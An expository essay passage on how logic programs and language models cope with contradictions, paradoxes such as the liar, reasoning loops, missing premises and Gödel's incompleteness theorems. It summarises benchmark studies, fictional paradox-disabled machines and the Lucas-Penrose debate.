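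*Qiana* (Coumes, Paris and colleagues, 2025) traces the general idea to McCarthy, who wrote ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c". The bread robot could store "The bakery is not shut" in the context of what the neighbour says. Its own beliefs would then be consistent, because the bakery can be shut even if the neighbour says it isn't.

But to learn anything from the neighbour, the robot needs a rule that copies sentences from his context into its own. Coumes and colleagues give the example of a rule that whatever Friar Laurence says in *Romeo and Juliet* is true. A similar rule for the neighbour would bring back the contradiction. Contexts therefore work best where the designers know in advance which sources to keep apart. *Qiana* also allows paraconsistent reasoning inside a context, so a program could represent a neighbour who contradicts himself without concluding that he believes everything.

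### A broken chain in a language model

Language models have no stored rule that would make them infer every statement from a contradiction, and no built-in truth maintenance system. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested what they do instead, using sixteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Seven were instruction-tuned models that gave short answers, and nine were reasoning models. All could run on one or two consumer graphics cards, and the largest had 27 billion parameters.

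Every problem consisted of "if-then" rules about meaningless labels, and the model had to answer True, False or Indeterminate. In the first phase the rules formed a chain: if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on. Given that X₀ holds, the model had to judge whether the last label does. Islam and colleagues repeatedly doubled the chain from 1 step to 128, with 20 problems at each length. All seven instruction-tuned models still answered every problem correctly at 128 steps. Most reasoning models scored 95% or more, and the lowest score was 70%.

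The second phase kept the chain at four steps and added between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules. Most models still did well with 32. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% with 32, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64, while several others still scored 100% with 128.

In the third phase, Islam and colleagues added a contradiction to a five-step chain. The rules implied X₂, but another premise stated that X₂ is false, and the question was whether X₅ is true. A model had to work out X₂ to find the conflict, because comparing that premise with the question would not reveal it. They counted only "Indeterminate" as correct.

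| Model | 128-step chain | Contradictory premises |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 100% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 70% | 73% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, smaller graphics card | 100% (3 problems) | 71% (7 problems) |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 95% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 95% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 85% | 53% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, larger graphics card | 95% | 48% |
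| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning | 100% | 8% |
| Seven instruction-tuned models | 100% | 0% to 0.3% |

The instruction-tuned models usually followed the chain and answered True. Two of them were given 320 contradictory problems each and gave the counted answer only once in total. The position of the contradiction affected the reasoning models' scores, but not in a consistent direction. The distilled Llama model scored 90% when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first, while DeepSeek R1 14B did better when it came first.

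The near-zero scores overstate the models' failure, because the prompt never told them how to label inconsistent premises and "True" is a defensible answer. Classical logic permits both "True" and "False" here, and a Prolog program given the same chain would answer yes. The scores in the earlier phases are also less impressive than they look, because the right answer to every problem was "True". A program that printed "True" without reading anything would score 100% on the chains and 0% on the contradictions, as several of the instruction-tuned models did. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they need a better balance of answers to separate these explanations. They also tested no frontier systems, and most of the reasoning models were tested on 40 contradictory problems, so the true rate behind a score of 73% could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 84%.

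Telling the model that the premises might conflict removes one of these doubts. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), the prompt described where objects lay on an imaginary map and explicitly allowed the answer that the descriptions were inconsistent. All 380 test cases were inconsistent. GPT-4o noticed this in 15% of them, while the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini noticed it in 58% and 99%. Because no case was consistent, the test could not measure how often the models would report a contradiction where there was none.

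A language model can identify a contradiction in its premises without changing its answer. Bao and colleagues gave GPT-4o problems with a contradictory fact inserted. When the premises were that A implies B, A is true and B is false, the model often identified the inconsistency but still concluded B.

### Tax returns and conflicting documents

Stronger models make a similar mistake on more practical work. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gave six commercial and open-weight models US tax cases and asked for the tax due, or a null answer if the facts did not determine it. In 108 of the cases, the researchers had inserted a conflicting fact, such as that Alice and Bob file jointly when the text also said they file separately.

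Four of the models, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, answered about 89% to 97% of the unaltered cases correctly, allowing a margin of 10%. On the contradictory cases, they declined to answer at most 15% of the time and gave the same answer as for the unaltered case 63% to 76% of the time. This is nearly the opposite of explosion, in which a naive prover can derive any conclusion from a contradiction.

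The models were willing to decline when information was missing. When Sadowski and Chudziak removed a necessary figure, such as Alice's income, the same four models almost never gave the original answer. They could also find most of the contradictions, flagging 75% to 83% when asked only to check whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. Running this check alongside the calculation, and withholding the answer whenever it found a conflict, raised the rate of declining to at least 70% and lowered accuracy on the unaltered cases by no more than about five percentage points.

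Conflicts between documents are harder to score, because one document may be right. For *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 sets of conflicting evidence. Some contained logical premises with one or two disruptive statements added, or two chains of medical reasoning, only one of which reached the right diagnosis. On these, Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose the correct conclusion 44.3% of the time, GPT-5 43.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.4%. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's score fell from 90% with consistent evidence to 47% with conflicting evidence in one setting.

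Yang and colleagues also examined the internal calculations of two open-weight models and found patterns that distinguished conflicting from consistent evidence. As in the tax cases, the models' answers did not reflect this distinction. The models' summaries also relied too heavily on whichever piece of evidence came first.

Prompting a model to be cautious does little to help. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano write short reports from documents that disagreed. About half the claims in the reports were supported by one document and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge and to mention disagreements lowered that share by only one or two percentage points. The measure is somewhat harsh, since a balanced sentence such as "One source says the bakery is open and another says it is shut" can count as two contradicted claims.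 Finding the conflicts was much easier. When Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each claim with one document at a time and a program combined the results, they classified 93% of test claims correctly.

People often respond to a contradiction by looking for an explanation that makes both statements true. For example, the bakery may be shut to customers but open for collecting orders. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, asked thirteen models to do this for 195 pairs of apparently contradictory sentences. An explanation succeeded if it was compatible with the first sentence and the two together implied the second. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 62% of the time without writing out its reasoning and 63% when it did. Another language model judged the explanations, so these figures are approximate. Even so, a language model can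 propose an explanation that nobody listed, whereas Doyle's system could explain the neighbour's remark only because a programmer had already supplied the possibility of special hours.

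## Paradoxical sentences and machines that cannot stop

The contradiction about the bakery arose because the robot and the neighbour disagreed, but "This sentence is false" seems to produce a contradiction without any disagreement. For decades, writers have imagined using that sentence, or something close to it, to disable a machine.

### Three machines and a liar

Gordon R. Dickson's story "The Monkey Wrench" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in August 1951. As Schlock Value's *Monkey Wrench* retells it, a computer called the Brain runs a weather station on Venus, and its keeper, Burke, thinks nobody can break it. Cary, a visiting lawyer, bets that he can. He tells the Brain to reject the statement he is making, because "all the statements I make are incorrect". The Brain locks up and Cary wins the bet, but the same circuits keep the station habitable, so the two men are left to die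 in a blizzard.

In the *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd" (1967), androids hold Captain Kirk's crew captive. *Star Trek The Original Series "I, Mudd"* (2016) recounts how Spock comes to suspect that a central control directs all the androids, which turns out to be an android called Norman. In the dialogue reproduced by TrekCore, Kirk tells Norman that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd then says that he is lying. Norman reasons that Mudd must be telling the truth, and therefore must be lying, until smoke rises from Norman's head.

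The idea appears as a joke in the 2011 video game *Portal 2*. An artificial intelligence called GLaDOS tries to disable a dim-witted rival, Wheatley, with "This sentence is false", while reminding herself not to think about it. Wheatley answers "true", adds that he may have heard that one before, and is unharmed.

Dickson's and *Star Trek*'s plots work only if the sentence has no answer and the machine cannot stop looking for one. Cary's sentence does not meet the first condition. If he has ever made a correct statement, his claim that all his statements are incorrect is false and creates no contradiction, so the Brain could have answered "False."

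### Why the liar has no answer

"This sentence is false" is a real paradox, known as the liar. Call the sentence L. If L is true, then L is false, because that is what it means. If L is false, then "L is false" is correct, so L is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition is L = 1 − L. Its only solution is one half, which is not a truth value in classical logic. For "This sentence is true", known as the truth-teller, the equation is L = L, which both values satisfy.

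In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski traced the trouble to the language in which people state the liar. He held that an adequate definition of truth must imply every sentence of this form:

"The bakery is shut" is true if and only if the bakery is shut.

For L, the pattern gives "L is true if and only if L is false". A language is therefore inconsistent if it can refer to its own sentences, applies "true" to all of them according to this pattern, and uses classical logic. Explosion would then make every sentence provable.

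Tarski's remedy was to ban formal languages from defining their own truth. Sentences about bakeries belong to one language, and sentences about whether those are true belong to a second language above it. A third language describes truth in the second, and so on. Nobody can write the liar sentence in this system, because its word "false" would have to belong to a higher language than the sentence that contains it. A programmer can apply the ban to the bread robot by storing only sentences about bread and shops and having a separate program label them true or false.

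Saul Kripke pointed out in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) that ordinary speech does not come sorted into levels. In his example, John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each remark would have to stand a level above the other, which is impossible. Yet if Dean has also said something true about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false and no paradox arises. Facts about what else people have said can therefore decide whether a sentence is paradoxical, so a filter that examined only the wording could not screen out the paradoxical sentences for a machine.

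### Kripke's step-by-step evaluation

Kripke kept a single language with its own word "true", but allowed some sentences to have no truth value. Evaluation begins with every sentence unknown and proceeds in rounds. In each round, a sentence receives a value if the values already known settle it. "A is false" receives a value only after A does, but an "or" sentence becomes true as soon as either half is true, and an "and" sentence becomes false as soon as either half is false.

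| Sentence | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bakery is shut | Unknown | True | True | True |
| B: A is false | Unknown | Unknown | False | False |
| C: B is false | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| L: L is false | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Round 1 settles A from the facts, and the values of B and C follow in turn. L never gets a value, because its value depends on itself. A fourth round would change nothing, so the evaluation is finished. With a finite list of sentences, evaluation always finishes, because every round except the last must settle at least one more sentence.

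Kripke calls sentences that eventually receive a truth value "grounded". The liar and the truth-teller are both ungrounded, although the truth-teller involves no contradiction. An ungrounded sentence may therefore be paradoxical or merely unsettled.

The standard objection uses a stronger sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it has no value, it is not true, which seems to make it correct. Kripke's language cannot express that a sentence lacks a value. Saying so requires a richer language, and Kripke acknowledged that this brings back a trace of Tarski's hierarchy. Philosophers still argue about whether any theory avoids it. A program can print "no value" next to L and move on to the next sentence without settling that dispute.

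### Making the evaluator stop

It is easy to write a program that does what the Brain did. Suppose a program evaluates "X is false" by evaluating X and reversing the result. To evaluate L, it must first evaluate L, which requires evaluating L again, and so on. Each unfinished evaluation takes up some memory, so the program soon runs out and crashes. Another careless design starts by guessing that L is true, works out what follows, replaces the guess with the result, and repeats. The value then alternates between true and false indefinitely, much like Norman's reasoning.

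Small changes prevent both. The programmer can set a limit on the number of steps, or have the program keep a list of unfinished evaluations and stop when it meets a sentence that is already on the list. The program could also try every possible assignment of true and false, and choose among four answers:

- True, if at least one assignment is consistent and the sentence is true in all of those.
- False, if at least one is consistent and the sentence is false in all of those.
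- Underdetermined, if the sentence is true in some consistent assignments and false in others.
- Inconsistent, if no assignment is consistent.

A program can test a set of self-referential sentences by trying every way of marking them true or false. The liar ("This sentence is false") is inconsistent because neither value works, and the truth-teller ("This sentence is true") is underdetermined because both do. The search always ends, because n sentences have only 2ⁿ assignments, though 30 sentences already have about a billion. First-order logic is only semi-decidable, which means that a search for a proof may run forever if no proof exists, so a program that works in it still needs a step limit.

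A looping evaluator need not disable the rest of the machine either. Operating systems have long divided the processor's time among programs, so the heating can keep running while another program loops. Many unattended devices also have a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the device if its program fails to send a regular signal. Dickson's station lacks both, so its failure has more to do with engineering than with logic.

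A language model does the same kind of arithmetic whatever its prompt says, so it cannot get stuck partway through computing a token, even when given the liar paradox. But nothing in the network fixes how many tokens it will write, so it could keep writing about a paradox until it reached its operator's limit. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model answers correctly and whether it stops on its own.

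### False alarms about paradox

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested whether language models report contradictions where there are none. One of his examples has three statements:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

Although this looks like a paradox, it has exactly one solution, in which A and B are true and C is false. Kripke's rounds give none of the sentences a truth value, because A's value depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on both A's and B's. The solution can be found by trying both values for A. If A is true, then B is true and C is false, which is consistent because C wrongly claims that A is false. If A is false, then B is false and C is true, which is a contradiction because C also claims that B is true.

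Bae built 56 circular systems of this kind, each with four to six statements and exactly one solution. The prompt explained the four answers listed above, so "inconsistent" was always wrong. For each system he also made a non-circular twin by replacing the references that closed a circle with their values in the solution. Treated in this way, the example could become:

- A: "The constant TRUE."
- B: "The constant TRUE."
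- C: "A is false and B is true."

The solution is the same, but two rounds are now enough to reach it. A third version, the constraint twin, listed the original conditions as requirements on bits that equal 0 or 1, without mentioning truth. Bae gave all three versions to four open-weight models.

| Model | "Inconsistent", circular | "Inconsistent", non-circular twin | "Inconsistent", constraint twin | Correct, circular | Correct, non-circular twin |
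|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% |
| All four | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% |

Models wrongly called the circular systems inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than their non-circular twins. Unusual wording does not explain the gap, which was 37 points when Bae compared the circular systems with non-circular ones whose text was about equally predictable to each model. Difficulty alone does not explain it either, since the constraint twins were the hardest version, with only 18% answered correctly, but received the fewest verdicts of inconsistency.

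Bae also used plain arithmetic statements, such as that 35 and 34 make 70, to derive a measure that separates true statements from false ones in each model's internal state. He applied it to the last token of each puzzle's question, before the model had written anything, to test whether it could separate true answers from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.69 to 0.85 for the non-circular twins, depending on the model, but only 0.44 to 0.51 for the circular systems. It was also close to chance for the constraint twins. Bae concludes that when models cannot settle the value of a circle of statements about truth, they treat the circle as a sign of contradiction. This rule of thumb works for the liar but fails for every circular system that has a solution.

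A smaller test used self-referring sentences in ordinary English. Qwen3-VL correctly labelled every liar inconsistent and every truth-teller underdetermined. It also answered "inconsistent" for "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false", but the right answer is "false". The sentence cannot be true, since its two halves conflict, but it can be false, because a false sentence may describe something impossible. The model mistook a sentence with contradictory content for one that has no consistent truth value.

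The main effect is well supported, though individual answers were unstable. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 answers stayed the same, but the gap between circular systems and their twins remained. The gap for Llama 3.2 11B alone could be due to chance. All four models are fairly small or dated, none is a specialised reasoning model, and the most accurate one showed one of the two smallest effects. The 31-point figure should not be applied to the leading systems of late 2026.

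Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, was similarly quick to call things paradoxes. He started with 17 cases, including the liar paradox, a square circle, and a ship whose planks are all replaced. Each case had an original statement, three rewordings and a harmless control, for 85 prompts in total. For "This sentence is false", the control was "The previous sentence is false". The model had to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

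Gemma chose the expected label for 47 of the 85 prompts, or 55%. It answered "paradox" 58 times, including for 31 of the 32 paradoxes, 12 of 24 plain contradictions and 8 of 17 harmless controls. Its near-perfect score on paradoxes is therefore weak evidence that it can recognize them, since a program that always printed "paradox" would have got all 32 right. Seventeen cases and one small model cannot show how often models overuse the label, and Lee acknowledges that some of the expected labels are open to dispute. Both experiments show why a test of paradoxes needs harmless examples that look similar.

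Researchers have given newer models a different puzzle. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on them, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and members of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that wrote out their reasoning and 40 for models that did not.

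Zheng and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that they recalled a known rule instead of working out what the speaker must believe. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. Moore's sentences are not self-referential, so these results do not show how the same models would handle Bae's circles. They do suggest that models handle a paradox better when it is well known. The liar paradox appears in many textbooks, so a model that explains it well may be recalling an explanation it has already seen.

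### Reasoning that goes in circles

Reasoning models sometimes get stuck on problems that contain no paradox. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each setting. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times.

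The rate depends heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, if there are two possible tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, these become 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token.

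| Model | Responses that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ 32B | 4% |

Within each family, larger models looped less, and higher temperatures removed most of the loops. Loops were also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% to easy ones. The Phi-4 models were an exception, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

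The most telling comparison is between QwQ and the OpenThinker3 models, which developers made by distillation. This means training a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher", in this case QwQ. A perfect student would loop as often as its teacher, but the smallest student looped in 30% of its responses and QwQ in 4%, so the difference must come from what the student failed to learn.

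Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which such failures produce loops. In the first, the useful next step is hard to learn, but an easy step backwards is always available. Suppose that in the training text the writer moves forward 70% of the time and restarts 30% of the time, and that there are five possible ways forward, of which a different one is right in each problem. A student that cannot tell which one is right divides the 70% equally among them, so each has a probability of 14%, while restarting still has 30%. At temperature 0 the student restarts every time, even though the writer usually moved forward. In general, if restarting has probability p and there are n indistinguishable ways forward, the loop begins once p is greater than (1 − p)/n.

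To test this, they trained a small network from scratch to find its way through a maze with five branches. At temperature 0 it went back and forth between the entrance and the junction and solved only 5% of the mazes, whereas picking a branch at random would have solved 20%. When they shortened the branches, which made the right one easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

The second cause can produce loops without a hard step. In another version of the maze, the training examples chose among the five branches at random, so each should have had a probability of 20%. The network's estimates were slightly off and tended to err in the same direction each time it returned to the junction. At temperature 0, even a tiny preference determines the choice, so the network repeatedly entered the same dead end. It visited its most-visited branch about 12 times on average and solved 44% of the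 mazes. With some randomness in the choice, it solved about 99%. Training on examples that slightly favoured unvisited branches removed the loops even at temperature 0.

A loop also strengthens itself, because repeated text makes further repetition more probable. Raising the temperature can break the loop, but it doesn't correct what the network has learned. On a version of the first maze whose training examples sometimes tried a wrong branch, the network at temperature 1 still averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Mazes are much simpler than mathematics, so these experiments show that the causes can produce loops but don't measure how much each contributes in a real model.

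In a real case that comes close to the stories, OpenThinker3 1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in even positions. Then it set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0, a digit that isn't allowed. The model noted the contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. Like Norman, it kept returning to a contradiction, but this problem has an answer, and the model's own mistake caused the contradiction.

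### Questions with a missing premise

A question can also lack an answer because it leaves something out. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, and compared responses to the incomplete and complete versions. GPT-4o judged whether each response declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

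| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Declined when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 56% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |

The first two are ordinary language models, and their responses became slightly shorter. The reasoning models' responses became about two to four times longer, but these models were usually no better at spotting the gap. The simplest example was "What is the value of a?", with no further information. DeepSeek R1 wrote thousands of tokens before answering 2.

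The models' reasoning usually included the right diagnosis early on. In 95.5% of DeepSeek R1's responses to the incomplete school problems, the reasoning text mentioned that the question might have no definite answer, on average in about the second step. The model then reread the question, guessed what the user meant, and checked its guesses. Models did much the same with the contradictory tax cases that Sadowski and Chudziak tested.

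Fan and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. Developers reward reasoning models for correctly solving answerable problems, with little penalty for length, so the models get few chances to learn that stopping can be right. Distillation can transfer this behavior to other models. After training on only 50 of DeepSeek R1's responses to unanswerable questions, a 7-billion-parameter model that had not shown the behavior began to write longer responses and declined to answer less often.

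All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the habit may have weakened since. The newer models in Sadowski and Chudziak's test would decline to answer when a tax case lacked a necessary figure, but the test did not compare the length of their reasoning. The looping rates also warrant some caution, because Pipis and colleagues tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters, and developers generally advise against running reasoning models at temperature 0. Neither study can show how often the leading models of late 2026 get stuck.

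### The seahorse emoji

In the autumn of 2025, users found that asking whether there is a seahorse emoji could send even leading chatbots into a loop. There is no such emoji, although many people remember one. ChatGPT and other systems often answered yes, printed a fish or a horse, took it back, printed another wrong emoji, and sometimes continued for many lines.

Theia Vogel, a programmer who studies language models, offered an explanation in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). She examined the intermediate layers of Llama 3.3 70B by converting each layer's numbers into tokens as though it were the last. In the later layers she found a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", as she would expect before a real emoji. But the network's final step can only output existing tokens. It outputs those that best match the combination, and because there is no seahorse emoji, the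 result is some other animal.

The earlier layers receive no information about this substitution until the wrong emoji becomes part of the text. The model is then likely to attempt a correction, but it builds the same combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" and fails in the same way. Vogel's evidence comes from one open-weight model, so this explanation is only plausible for the others. The pattern fits the second cause that Pipis and colleagues describe, in which a model returns to the same point and repeats the same error. A later model may answer the question correctly because it has learned about this famous example, so its success would not show that developers had removed the underlying weakness.

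The seahorse question has a short, true answer ("no"), and so do the contest problems on which reasoning models looped. Real paradoxes seem less likely to cause loops. Bae's prompts included 36 circular systems with no consistent assignment, and he ran every model at temperature 0, where loops are most common. Only 4% of responses reached his limit of 4,096 tokens, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 70B never reached it. The comparison is rough, because ordinary language models loop less than reasoning models in any case. Still, the evidence suggests that imperfect learning is the main cause of the loops, and gives little reason to blame logical impossibility. Better training could therefore reduce the loops, though it could not give the liar sentence a truth value.

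## Limits of proof and of self-trust

The liar sentence has no truth value in classical logic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel constructed a similar sentence that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved". It causes no contradiction, and Gödel used it to show that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements of arithmetic. Some philosophers concluded that no machine could equal a human mind. AI researchers later used the same mathematics to argue that a machine that acts only on what it can prove might be unable to trust its own reasoning.

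### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are sentences it takes as given, and inference rules. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no formal system that meets these three conditions is complete:

- It is consistent, so it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
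- A program can list its axioms.
- It contains a certain amount of arithmetic, including both addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

A system that breaks one of the conditions may be complete. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, by explosion. A system whose axioms were all the truths of arithmetic would be complete too, but no program could list its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives examples of complete systems with too little arithmetic, such as the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication.

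Gödel's proof begins by turning sentences into numbers. Suppose "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2. The formula "0 = 0" can then become 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone who factorises 90 can recover the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. Because checking a proof is mechanical, the system can do it by calculating with these numbers. It can therefore express "the sentence with number n is provable" as a statement of arithmetic.

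Gödel also needed a sentence that refers to itself without using the word "this". The philosopher W. V. Quine later found a way to show the trick in English. Take the phrase "cannot be proved when added to its own quotation", and add it to its own quotation:

"Cannot be proved when added to its own quotation" cannot be proved when added to its own quotation.

This describes the result of a procedure, and anyone who carries out the procedure gets the same sentence back. Gödel did the equivalent with numbers and obtained a sentence, G, for which the system proves:

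G if and only if G is not provable.

Suppose the system proves G. It can check that proof by calculation, so it also proves that G is provable. That amounts to proving not-G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which is what G states, so G is true. If the system proves only truths, it does not prove not-G either. Gödel needed slightly more than consistency for this last step, but J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a modified sentence.

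No sentence is unprovable in every system. Anyone can add G as an axiom and prove it in one line, although the enlarged system then has a new Gödel sentence. Some sentences that a system can neither prove nor disprove come from ordinary mathematics. Goodstein's theorem states that every sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using methods stronger than those of Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem.

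The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The argument that a consistent system does not prove G is simple enough for the system itself to carry out, so it proves "If this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do.

### Minds against machines

Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that these results refute the idea that the mind is a machine. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so someone could write them down as the axioms and rules of a formal system. Whatever the machine asserts about arithmetic would be a theorem of that system. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence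 is true, so the machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind.

Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, described this as a game in which his opponent must commit to one particular machine and "the mind always has the last word." If the opponent adds the missing sentence, Lucas finds the Gödel sentence of the improved machine. The opponent might add a routine that produces Gödel sentences forever, but this routine is a finite rule, so the machine that contains it has another Gödel sentence.

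The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made similar claims in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human consciousness does not follow an algorithm, and looked to quantum mechanics for an explanation. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if such an argument is sound, no computer could have all the cognitive abilities of a person.

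Most logicians reject the argument. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen names Gödel and Turing as its earliest critics. Turing answered it before Lucas wrote. In a February 1947 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems do not limit how much intelligence a machine might show if it is not expected to be infallible. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) granted that any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but replied that people often answer wrongly too and that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits.

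Lucas compared human inconsistencies to the occasional malfunctions of a machine that normally operates consistently. He thought that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrected its mistakes. He considered a machine that adopts unproved sentences as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction, and he insisted that any definite rule for doing so would have a Gödel sentence. This overlooks the theorem's condition that a program can list the axioms. In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied machines that may change each answer a finite number of times. An observer can't be sure at any stage which answers are final, and the answers on which such a machine eventually settles may form a set that no program can list, which Gödel's theorem does not cover.

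Putnam had already raised a more damaging objection in 1960. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that conditional itself. To do better than the machine, Lucas would have to know that its system is consistent, and even experts cannot always tell. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the theorem might not apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

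Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but held that we must assume our own consistency for thought to be possible. However, needing an assumption is poor evidence that it is true. Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in 1967: a person may well be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed that the mind does surpass machines, but acknowledged that his theorems did not prove it.

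Penrose's 1994 book contains a subtler version of the argument. If mathematicians knew that their methods never lead to falsehoods, and also learned that those methods are equivalent to some program, they could prove a sentence that the program cannot prove, which is a contradiction. Penrose blamed the assumption that the methods are equivalent to a program. David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that the contradiction comes from assuming the mathematicians know their methods are sound, because any reasoner that claims to be certain of its own soundness reaches a contradiction, whether or not it is a machine.

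### Whether language models inherit the theorem

A language model with fixed parameters, together with the code that picks its tokens, is a computer program, so every limit on what programs can compute applies to it. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) rightly observes that a language model cannot decide for every program whether that program will eventually stop, because Turing proved that no algorithm can. But this limit applies to all software, so it cannot explain errors specific to language models.

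Some authors go further and use Gödel's incompleteness theorems to explain hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models, "as complex formal systems, inherit this limitation", and that factual errors and logical inconsistencies are therefore unavoidable.

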